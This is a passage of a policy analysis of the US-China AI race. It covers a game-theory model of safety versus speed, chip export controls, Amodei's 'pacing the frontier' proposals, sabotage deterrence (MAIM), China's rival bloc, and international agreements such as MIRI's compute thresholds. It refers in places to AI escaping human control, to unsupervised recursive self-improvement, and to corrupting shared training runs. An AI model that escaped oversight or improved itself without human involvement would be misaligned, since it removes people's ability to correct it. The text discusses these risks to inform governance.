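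Bauschard finds an inconsistency in Amodei's position. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control when he discusses safety, but he assumes that equally powerful systems will obey Beijing when he discusses China. Both outcomes are possible, but each makes the other less likely, and anyone arguing for racing has to estimate the probability of each.

### A model of speed and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the choice between speed and safety as a simple game. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill, *c*, between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for lower skill by cutting safety. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

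A team gets 1 point if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is enmity. When enmity is 0, teams don't care which of them wins safely. When it is 1, a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster, which is roughly the view of someone who fears permanent authoritarian rule as much as extinction.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. The game then reaches an equilibrium, a point where no team can do better by changing its choice alone, when every team chooses

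s = μ / (ne)

or full safety, if the formula gives more than 1. The number of teams and their enmity multiply each other. Halving the number of teams makes the race safer, but doubling the enmity undoes the whole gain.

The result changes if everyone can see everyone's skill. Let Δ be the leader's margin in skill over the second-best team. The second team could win by setting its own safety just below *s* − Δ, which would earn it about *s* − Δ points. If it lets the leader win, it earns (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, so the leader can safely go up to

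s = Δ / e

A coalition could change both terms in this formula. It could lengthen the lead, which raises Δ and lets the leader be more careful, but it could also provoke the rival, which raises *e* and forces the leader to be less careful. With a margin of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.5. If excluding the rival doubled the enmity, the leader would need twice the margin to be equally safe.

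In a numerical example, three American laboratories and one Chinese laboratory compete, with μ at 0.6 and enmity at 0.4. The American laboratories then merge into one coalition project, leaving two teams. The table gives the chance of a disaster, averaged over the possible levels of skill.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 63% | 70% |
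| 2 | 0.4 | 25% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 63% | 75% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 70% | 80% |

If enmity stays the same, the merger makes a disaster much less likely. If excluding China doubles the enmity, the merger leaves the risk unchanged in the third column and raises it in the fourth. When everyone knows everyone's skill, the merger stops reducing the risk once enmity has risen by about two thirds.

In every row, the risk is higher when the teams know more. Armstrong and his co-authors found this surprising because openness usually seems to build trust. But a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows that a small cut in safety would put it ahead. AI companies publish test scores for most of their models, so the real race is probably closer to the fourth column, although their unreleased models remain hidden.

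The danger also depends on how much skill matters compared with taking risks, measured by μ. If μ were 1.2 instead of 0.6, the risk with four teams that knew nobody's skill would fall from 63% to 25%. Chip controls might have a similar effect by making the race depend more on computing power, which China could not replace by skipping safety tests.

The game gives the merged project no more skill than a single laboratory, so it leaves out the longer lead that a merger would bring and understates how much danger the merger would remove. But it also assumes that every team is equally hostile to every other. American laboratories probably fear a Chinese victory more than they fear each other's, so on this count merging them would remove less danger than the table suggests.

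Later models use growth rates and dates instead of abstract skill. Sytsma's 2026 simulations for RAND don't model choices about safety, but they give an idea of what a cautious leader might lose. Cutting the leader's head start from 24 months to three lowered its chance of becoming 100 times richer than the follower from about 60% to a little over 40%. If his assumptions are right, a coalition that spent 21 of its 24 months on safety before growth took off would keep about 70% of its original chance of economic dominance.

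### China's effort before and after the chip controls

If exclusion made China race harder, its spending should have jumped after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. China's national chip investment fund raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 (47% more) and 344 billion in 2024 (another 69% more). The larger increase came after the controls, which fits that prediction.

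But other causes could explain it. Demand for AI chips rose around the world after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, which gave any government that wanted a chip industry reason to invest more. Comparing with earlier years is also difficult because the United States had already restricted Huawei in May 2019, before the second round of the fund. In 2017, before anyone proposed an allied AI coalition, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, so China would have raced to some extent even if the United States had not excluded it.

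Companies' behaviour is slightly better evidence. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have ordered AI chips from Huawei, which American export controls gave them a strong reason to do. Their money helps Huawei improve its chips, so the controls have strengthened a competitor that Nvidia might otherwise have kept small. But McGuire says the shortage of chips still limits Chinese investment in data centres.

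China can therefore race harder and still fall further behind. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that the Chinese government was willing and able to mobilise resources for strategic technologies, but that China's best AI chips were falling further behind American ones, in significant part because of American and allied export controls. In the formula above, both the leader's margin and the enmity may have grown. The race became safer only if the margin grew faster than the enmity. Spending figures indicate how much China wants to catch up, but they cannot settle this question because they do not measure how much safety it would give up to do so.

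### Amodei's proposal and Beijing's reply

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps for using the American lead to improve safety. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. Second, democratic governments and their companies would agree on safety standards and limit how fast AI improved. Third, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

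Amodei thinks democracies can slow AI development only as much as their lead over China allows, so he also asked Washington to tighten chip controls and stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. The controls would lengthen the lead, and companies in democracies could use the extra time to work on safety.

Chinese officials attacked the essay within days. The foreign ministry called it "fearmongering", and the state newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War script". Stan reported that the commerce ministry treated it as further proof that the United States wanted technological hegemony, although Amodei does not speak for the US government. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei admitted he would eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes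 with Chinese open-source models.

Earlier calls for a slowdown had not provoked such a response. In June and July, OpenAI's Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had said publicly that safety might require one. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, a Carnegie Endowment article, found that Chinese media gave these statements some coverage but officials did not reply. The official attacks began when Amodei combined the idea of a slowdown with plans to hold China back, and they mostly concerned how he described China, not the slowdown itself.

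This comparison supports the provocation argument better than the spending figures do, because the main proposal stayed the same while the treatment of China changed. The evidence is imperfect because Amodei's essay was also more detailed and prominent than the earlier statements. Harsh words from a ministry also do not show that any Chinese laboratory worked faster or tested less.

Sheehan and Zhuang also found that opinion outside the government was more sceptical than hostile. Many Chinese commentators doubted Amodei's motives or thought a slowdown was impractical. Some influential members of China's AI policy community said privately that they were increasingly worried about the risks of frontier AI and were interested in slowing development as one response. They might be easier to persuade if the proposal did not come with a demand for tighter export controls.

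The plan had little support in Washington or Europe either. Hsiao (2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*) reported that the president dismissed the idea within days and that European governments said halting AI was not an option. If the leading government thinks any slowdown helps its rival, a longer lead will not make it more careful. Davidson and Hadshar had warned that a national project could have the same problem.

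In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei continued to call for cooperation with China and export controls. He welcomed a new hotline for the American and Chinese governments to report AI incidents to each other. But he rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

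### The 60 to 90 day wait

The November essay proposes a legal waiting period for frontier models much more capable than earlier ones. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use such a model to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds its successor without human involvement or understanding.

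The waits would slow progress by less than their length suggests, because companies could continue their research with older models. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effect with a computer model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. AI research would then be fully automated about two months later than without the rule, and nearly all white-collar work about three and a half to five months later. These are middle estimates from very wide ranges.

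Even that delay could use up the three-month American lead in public models. If only American companies followed the rule and Chinese companies kept to their own pace, China could catch up or move ahead before AI had automated most office work. With the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, the United States could wait and still be well ahead.

Amodei answers such worries by saying that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He supports three bills in Congress that would help restrain China. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agrees with him on these points. Their answer is convincing for a two-month delay, but less convincing for the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September, which would use up most or all of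 even Anthropic's best-case lead.

Ordinary safety rules would reduce America's lead much less than slowing down would. The essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety legislation would add 1 to 2% to the cost of training a model. At 2%, a tenfold American advantage in compute would shrink to about 9.8-fold. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, that would shorten the lead by four days. Competition with China is therefore a poor reason to reject testing and reporting rules, though it is a more serious objection to delays of several months.

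### Have American companies spent their lead on caution?

Anthropic has voluntarily begun to slow down, but only slightly. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use it for research on making future models more capable. It also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors did not seem to mind.

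Lifland estimates that if Anthropic's two-week wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and of most white-collar work by about four. He estimates that postponing the training run would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay. Anthropic's other research, which is most of the work that leads to better models, continues during the postponement.

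In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and said Amodei was proposing to slow to 50. After reading the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a critical level of ability. In that case, six two-week waits would add at most 84 days.

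At the doubled pace METR found, two weeks of work achieves what took a month in 2025, so Anthropic's precautionary waits offset only a small part of the speed it has gained.

Competition at home helps explain why the companies have not slowed more. American companies share any lead over China, but each has American rivals much less than three months behind it. If Anthropic stopped for three months, OpenAI could take its customers even if no Chinese company caught up. Amodei says companies need government support to coordinate because some forms of coordination raise legal problems. A joint project would avoid these problems by putting the companies under one management. A supply-chain bloc would leave them unsolved, so its members could keep racing each other even with a long lead over China.

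Lifland doubts that any likely lead would be long enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown with Beijing. If that failed because China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing. On his view, a coalition should rely on its lead only after finding out that China won't slow down.

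## What could China do if it were left out?

If an allied coalition left China out, China would most likely build its own bloc while bargaining with the United States. By November 2026 it had founded an AI organisation with 38 members and agreed with Washington to hold talks on AI risks. China could also threaten the coalition's data centres, its chip supply from Taiwan and its access to minerals. These threats could delay the coalition by months, but none would reliably stop it.

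Belfield thinks a rival that cannot win the race has three options: accept American dominance, reach an agreement with Washington, or threaten to escalate until Washington backs down. A rival that still hopes to catch up can also recruit partners and keep racing. China has some reason to hope it can catch up, because its models have followed American ones closely.

### Accepting second place

China has accepted American dominance before. In the 1990s its leaders followed Deng Xiaoping's advice to keep a low profile while the economy grew. Waiting made sense because each year of growth narrowed the gap with the United States. If AI research sped up sharply, each year of waiting would widen the gap and could leave China permanently behind.

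China would also have to trust the winner. Under Forethought's proposal, the joint project would promise not to use AI to violate the sovereignty of countries that follow its rules. But China would be relying on that promise after it had stopped training its own frontier models. The allies would have to trust Washington too, but they would have votes, data centres and perhaps kill switches as leverage, while China would have only its nuclear weapons.

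China's recent purchases suggest that it does not want to depend on American technology. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was trying to build its own chips and so had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, although it could buy them under licence. He thought China was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Asia Times reported a consensus among Chinese commentators that more American restrictions would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

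### Sabotage as deterrence

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into a threat to that power's survival. Since each side could do this to the other, each would hesitate to bid for dominance. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

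The threatened state would start by spying on the project to track its progress. If it saw a bid for dominance, it could launch cyberattacks, disrupt the project's chip supply or sabotage its infrastructure. As a last resort, it could fire missiles at the data centres and the power plants that supply them. In theory it would never have to attack, because a rival that believed the threat would hold back.

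Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make this arrangement more stable. Each side would announce in advance what would provoke it and how it would respond. Both would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and they might agree on jointly controlled off switches. They would also deliberately leave their data centres open to attack, whereas Forethought wants a joint project to have security strong enough to keep out hostile states.

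If MAIM worked, China would have a veto, and the coalition could not become the single dominant power through AI alone. But there are several reasons to doubt that it would work.

China might not know when to attack, because an AI project can become far more capable without any visible change. Better algorithms alone could let the same data centre do six times as much work a year later. China might attack over a false alarm, or wait too long, until the coalition's AI could defend the project.

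An attack might also achieve too little. Bombs do not destroy what researchers know, and a project can keep copies of its model weights elsewhere. If the United States had 11 times China's compute, China would have to destroy about 91% of it to make the two sides' compute equal. Destroying half would shorten the American lead by less than five months.

Missile strikes on American soil could also start a nuclear war, so China's threat to launch them is believable only if its leaders think losing the AI race would be nearly as bad. A threat of secret cyberattacks is more believable because China could deny them, but they do less damage. The coalition could carry out the same cyberattacks on Chinese laboratories, perhaps more effectively if it had better AI.

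Even if two countries had equally capable models, they could still race to automate their factories and armed forces, and the winner might become dominant.

Sabotage is therefore more likely to slow the coalition than to stop it. A few well-timed cyberattacks on training runs might be enough for China to catch up if the coalition were only three months ahead, but with a two-year gap China would have to succeed repeatedly without provoking a war.

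### Pressure on Taiwan

China could blockade Taiwan, which would hurt the coalition without an attack on any of its members. Ships would have to get past the Chinese navy to deliver TSMC's chips. President Xi Jinping warned President Trump in May 2026 that mishandling Taiwan could provoke "an extremely dangerous situation", according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

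A blockade would stop much of the coalition's growth, but the chips it already had would keep running. At the rates Epoch AI estimates for 2026, Huawei would need 26 years to match Nvidia's production for that year. At the rate in the optimistic forecast for 2030, it would need 15 to 23 months.

A blockade of Taiwan would help China most around 2030 or later, if AI is still advancing at a moderate pace, though by then TSMC may make more of its best chips in the United States. In a fast takeoff, the coalition might need no new chips during the decisive months, and a blockade would come too late unless China began it well beforehand. Even a successful blockade would badly damage China's own trade and could lead to war with the United States.

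Forethought proposes leaving Taiwan out of the founding members. That would remove one provocation, but the coalition would depend just as much on Taiwanese factories.

### Limits on mineral exports

Restricting mineral exports is a safer way for China to apply pressure. It refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets of electric motors and precision machines. China can restrict exports gradually by delaying licences, and ease the restrictions if it gets what it wants.

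China used this power in 2025, when it restricted rare-earth exports during a trade dispute. That November it agreed to "effectively eliminate" its existing and proposed controls on critical minerals, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). It also promised to stop retaliating against American chip companies. In return, for a year, Washington suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted firms. China had already used its minerals to win a concession on technology controls.

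The dispute continued. Xi met Trump and Russian President Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen a year later, but they reached no new agreement on rare earths, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

China can also restrict exports to a single coalition member. In 2010, during a dispute over islands, shipments of Chinese rare earths to Japan largely stopped for about two months, though Beijing denied ordering an embargo. A member cut off this way, such as Japan or Germany, might press Washington to soften the chip controls. But each cutoff gives other countries more reason to open their own mines and refineries, which is one of the purposes of Pax Silica. Cutoffs are more useful for bargaining over particular rules than for stopping an AGI project, because companies can use their stockpiles for a while.

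### Do allied data centres make the coalition harder to stop?

Forethought's plan to place half of the project's compute outside the United States would protect it from destruction but expose it to more attempts at sabotage.

Suppose each of the nine founding countries had one site, and China had an 80% chance of destroying any site it attacked. If the attacks were independent, its chance of destroying all nine would be only 13% (0.8⁹). If it destroyed every allied site and no American one, the project would still have half its compute.

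But a saboteur may need to get into only one site to corrupt a training run that all nine share. If China had an independent 10% chance of breaking into each, its chance of getting into at least one would be 61% (1 − 0.9⁹).

Chinese missiles can easily reach data centres in Japan and South Korea, though both countries have defence treaties with the United States. Britain, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands are in NATO. An open attack on any of these countries could bring in the rest, so spreading data centres across them would make missile strikes riskier for China. It would do little to deter hackers, whose work is hard to trace.

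China could also pressure a host government without attacking anything. It could demand that the host close the site and threaten its trade or mineral supplies if it refused. Belfield's plan for a single cluster in the United States would give Beijing fewer chances to do this.

### Would allies calm fears of a surprise attack?

Belfield argues that including allies in an AI project would make China less likely to use force. Chinese leaders might fear that one American president could secretly decide to attack them with advanced AI. They would have less to fear from a joint project, because several governments and companies would first have to agree to an attack, and one of them might leak the plan.

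He adds that a joint project would produce useful evidence just by operating. The partners would have to tell one another when each training run would start, how long it would last, and what data and how much compute it would use. They could share some of this with China, along with edited versions of their safety tests. Since the members would build larger clusters step by step, outsiders could also be more confident that none of them was hiding an equally large one.

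A coalition might still be able to plan an attack in secret. In 1956 Britain, France and Israel planned an invasion of Egypt together without telling even the United States. An attack using a shared AI model might not need the partners' agreement. Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions, and whoever controlled the finished model could use it for a cyberattack without telling the other members.

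Records of training runs would not reveal such an attack, because they show how the partners built a model, not how anyone uses it. Allied membership would probably reassure China about a long military build-up, which many people would see, but much less about a sudden cyberattack. Membership would reassure China more if the allies had to approve military uses of the AI and had their own staff where it ran.

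### China's rival bloc

China has built its bloc around the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is headquartered in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026, according to People's Daily's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the founders. WAICO is outside the UN system, though UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

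By 9 November, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. The Chinese foreign ministry said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries, and invited more countries to join.

WAICO has more members than Pax Silica and a firmer legal form, since its members ratify an agreement. But of the founders that China Economic Review names, only China makes leading AI chips. The organisation gives Beijing diplomatic support, markets and access to minerals without adding much to its computing power.

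China's formal offer to developing countries is modest so far. Xi promised them 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. If these all went to the 37 other founding members, each would get about 27 a year.

Chinese models are probably a bigger attraction. Stanciuc writes that cheap open-weight models from China have been steadily taking market share from closed American ones. A government that downloads a model can run it on its own machines and adapt it to its own language. Neither Washington nor Beijing can then cut off access, as Washington did with Fable 5 in June. A country that fears another cut-off may find a permanently available model more useful than the best one, even if it is three months behind.

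Giving away Chinese models weakens the coalition's offer to share the benefits of AI, but it gives China limited control over users, because Beijing cannot threaten to take back a model it has already released. Users also need chips, and Huawei has few to spare for export, so many will run Chinese models on American hardware, which Washington can restrict.

The two blocs therefore overlap beyond Kazakhstan, which belongs to both. If Washington makes its partners choose a side, some governments might choose China's bloc. Others would choose the American one for its chips and keep using Chinese models, since they would still have the model files after signing a declaration.

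For now, China's bloc would do more to prevent a unipolar world in diplomacy than in technology. A coalition with a long lead in AI would still have that lead, however many countries joined WAICO. But the coalition would find it much harder to isolate China, which Amodei's entente strategy requires.

### What an agreement could offer China

Four proposals would offer China very different terms.

| Proposal | What China would give up | What it would receive |
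|---|---|---|
| Forethought's "good standing" | Training frontier models | Limited access, trade in AI products, a promise to respect its sovereignty, and a small share of the equity |
| Belfield's last phase | Threats against the project | Inspections and information about the coalition's training runs |
| Tegmark's national standards | AI that nobody knows how to control | Controllable AI, and a United States under similar rules |
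| MIRI's draft agreement | Large training runs and some AI research | The same limits on the United States, and joint leadership of the agreement |

#### Forethought's terms for outsiders

A country would be in good standing if it agreed to stop training frontier models. It could then use the project's AI cheaply, with some restrictions, and trade in AI products. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

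Forethought would divide half of the 10% of equity reserved for these countries equally among them, and half by population. If every country qualified, China would get about 0.9% of the project, though it has 17% of the world's people. If the project earned $10 trillion a year, China's share would be about $90 billion, or $64 per citizen. The American share would be about $15,000 per citizen, but the United States would have paid for its equity.

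China could buy more shares by joining as an ordinary member, but it would not get a veto. The nine founders would hold 67% of the votes, enough to pass major decisions even if China bought every share available to later members. Joining on these terms would be closer to accepting American dominance than to making an agreement between equals. The terms might still appeal to a small country with no hope of building AGI itself.

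#### Belfield's arms-control phase

Belfield would keep China out of the allied project, but in the last phase of his plan the project would become the main place where rivals checked each other's AI work. Chinese inspectors might visit the project's sites, as Russian and American inspectors visited each other's missile bases under the START treaties.

They could also monitor chips remotely. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be in use for a secret training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, so the project's work stays confidential.

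Inspections would reassure China without reducing the coalition's lead, so Beijing might want more. Its inspectors could confirm that the coalition was getting ahead but would have no power to stop it. Inspections would be most useful if both sides had also agreed on a limit for inspectors to check, but Belfield leaves such a treaty for future work.

#### Tegmark's parallel standards

Max Tegmark wants the US and China to each regulate their own companies, and thinks neither would need to trust the other at first. In *The Hopium Wars*, he distinguishes AGI from "tool AI", which people can control and use for particular goals, such as finding medicines or driving cars. Each government would allow any tool that met its safety standards. Companies could develop AGI only after showing that they could control it.

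He wants the proof to be numerical, as it is in other dangerous industries. Regulators require the chance of a nuclear meltdown to be below 0.0001% a year. Amodei has put the chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%, a range quoted in MIRI's draft agreement. Even 10% is 100,000 times the yearly limit for a reactor.

Tegmark expects that once the two countries have each adopted their own standards, they will find it useful to harmonise those standards. They would then press the rest of the world to follow, so that companies could not avoid regulation by moving to countries with weak regulators.

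This plan is attractive because each country would act out of self-interest, as it does when regulating drugs or aircraft. Xi promised in July to improve China's AI laws and standards to keep the technology "safe, reliable and controllable", according to China Economic Review. But the plan depends on both governments believing that AGI would be uncontrollable. If Chinese leaders thought they could control it, or suspected that Washington did, national self-interest would push them to build it first. Parallel standards include no way to detect a rival doing so.

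#### The MIRI agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies the danger that advanced AI could escape human control. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt, which might last for decades. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council, which other powerful states could join later.

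The agreement would set three levels of control:

| Compute used for training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a group of 16 would take 18 days to reach the lower threshold and almost five years to reach the upper one. To reach the upper threshold sooner, a cheat would need many hidden groups working together.

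Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips, and inspectors would track new ones from the factory. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, because otherwise smaller training runs would produce steadily more dangerous models. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2026 could match a run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP from a year earlier. DeepSeek used less than 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1, one of its best-known models.

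Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up the American lead, forgo useful AI and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction is intolerable. They also argue that neither country could stop the danger alone. They estimate that if the United States paused by itself, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

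Unlike the other plans, this agreement would give China equal status. The United States would lose the most, since it is ahead. The agreement is therefore realistic only if American leaders come to fear AI more than they fear China, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

### Ryan's case against a club of democracies

Ryan (2026) responded to Amodei's June 2026 essay within days in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, an article for the Toda Peace Institute. Ryan praised Amodei's call for governments to test and block dangerous models at home but criticised the international half of his plan.

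Ryan argues that a biological weapon designed with AI, or an AI that escaped control, could kill people in any country, including the coalition's members. Managing such risks requires verification, meaning the ability to see where the danger is, and legitimacy, meaning that the countries expected to obey the rules helped write them. He thinks a closed group would struggle to provide either. Developing countries, many of which have weak health systems and cyber defences, appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of benefits.

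He points to the nuclear age, when governments built institutions that included rivals as well as friends, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection system. He would begin with a UN General Assembly process on verifying frontier AI. The countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would help set testing standards, and a body that belongs to no single coalition would certify the most dangerous systems.

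Ryan also raises an objection to his own position, which is that the United States rejected a draft system for verifying the treaty banning biological weapons in 2001, after a decade of negotiation. He concludes that governments should start designing AI inspections early. The Soviet Union set a worse precedent when it signed the same treaty and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

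His argument is strongest on pandemics, cyberattacks and accidents, where a careless country outside the coalition could harm everyone inside it. It is weaker on speed. He wants the UN process to begin before the next major leap in AI, but a process that takes a decade would be far too slow for models that improve within months. A few countries could agree sooner, provided China was one of them.

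### What Trump and Xi agreed

During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The next round of talks was due in November.

The American announcement used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, as ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains. The White House said both leaders had agreed on that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but China's official statement still used "AI".

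Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. China's published account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), was less specific. It reported that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but it did not mention military decisions or whether the November dialogue had taken place. It also reported that Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence" and said the United States did not support independence for Taiwan.

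Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government explained how the military understanding would work. The understanding would be very hard to verify, because nobody outside a command centre can tell whether an officer considered an AI's advice or approved it without considering it. It also does not limit how powerful either country's AI may become.

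A broader treaty looked unlikely. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. But in an article after the leaders' meeting in May, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

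Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported analysts' warnings that the new limits would test the improvement in relations. China still went ahead with the meeting and, by Bessent's account, made a new promise about AI. So the two governments can discuss shared dangers while one denies chips to the other, at least when the promises require little of them. Whether China would accept limits on its own AI under the same conditions has not been tested.

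### When does a coalition lead to a wider agreement?

Western export controls are a discouraging precedent. From 1949, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. Russia joined CoCom's successor in 1996, but only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and China has never joined.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 without China, which joined in 1992 and did not have to change its political system or give up its nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had drafted the treaty together, so it was never an alliance against either. An AI coalition is more likely to grow into a wider agreement if China can join on terms its present government could accept. Amodei's condition that members give up AI-powered repression would make it much harder for China to join.

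A bargaining model based on James Fearon's work on the causes of war shows how the lead affects the chances of a deal. Suppose AGI would be worth 100 points if both sides cooperated, but racing would destroy 30 of them through accidents and conflict. If the coalition expected to get 60% of the remaining 70, racing would give it 42 points and China 28. Both would therefore prefer any agreement that gave the coalition between 42 and 72 points to racing. If a longer lead raised the coalition's expected share to 90%, racing would give it 63 points and China seven, and the acceptable range would shift to between 63 and 93.

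The bargaining range is 30 points wide in both cases, so a longer lead changes the terms of a deal without making one impossible. The danger comes when China expects the lead to grow quickly, because it might accept 30 points today and the coalition could offer it only eight a year later. If China cannot trust the coalition to keep the bargain, it may prefer to sabotage the project or blockade Taiwan while it still can. Inspections, shared off switches and limits on the speed of AI research would all make the coalition's promise easier to believe.

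Chip controls can help or hinder an agreement with China. MIRI's plan requires inspectors to track every new AI chip, which is practical while a few factories make nearly all of them. Most of those factories and their suppliers are in allied countries, so a supply-chain bloc could build much of the tracking system before China signed anything. But the controls push China to develop a separate chip industry that foreigners couldn't inspect without Beijing's consent. Until that industry catches up, the coalition can offer China chips, which it has a strong reason to want, in return for inspections.
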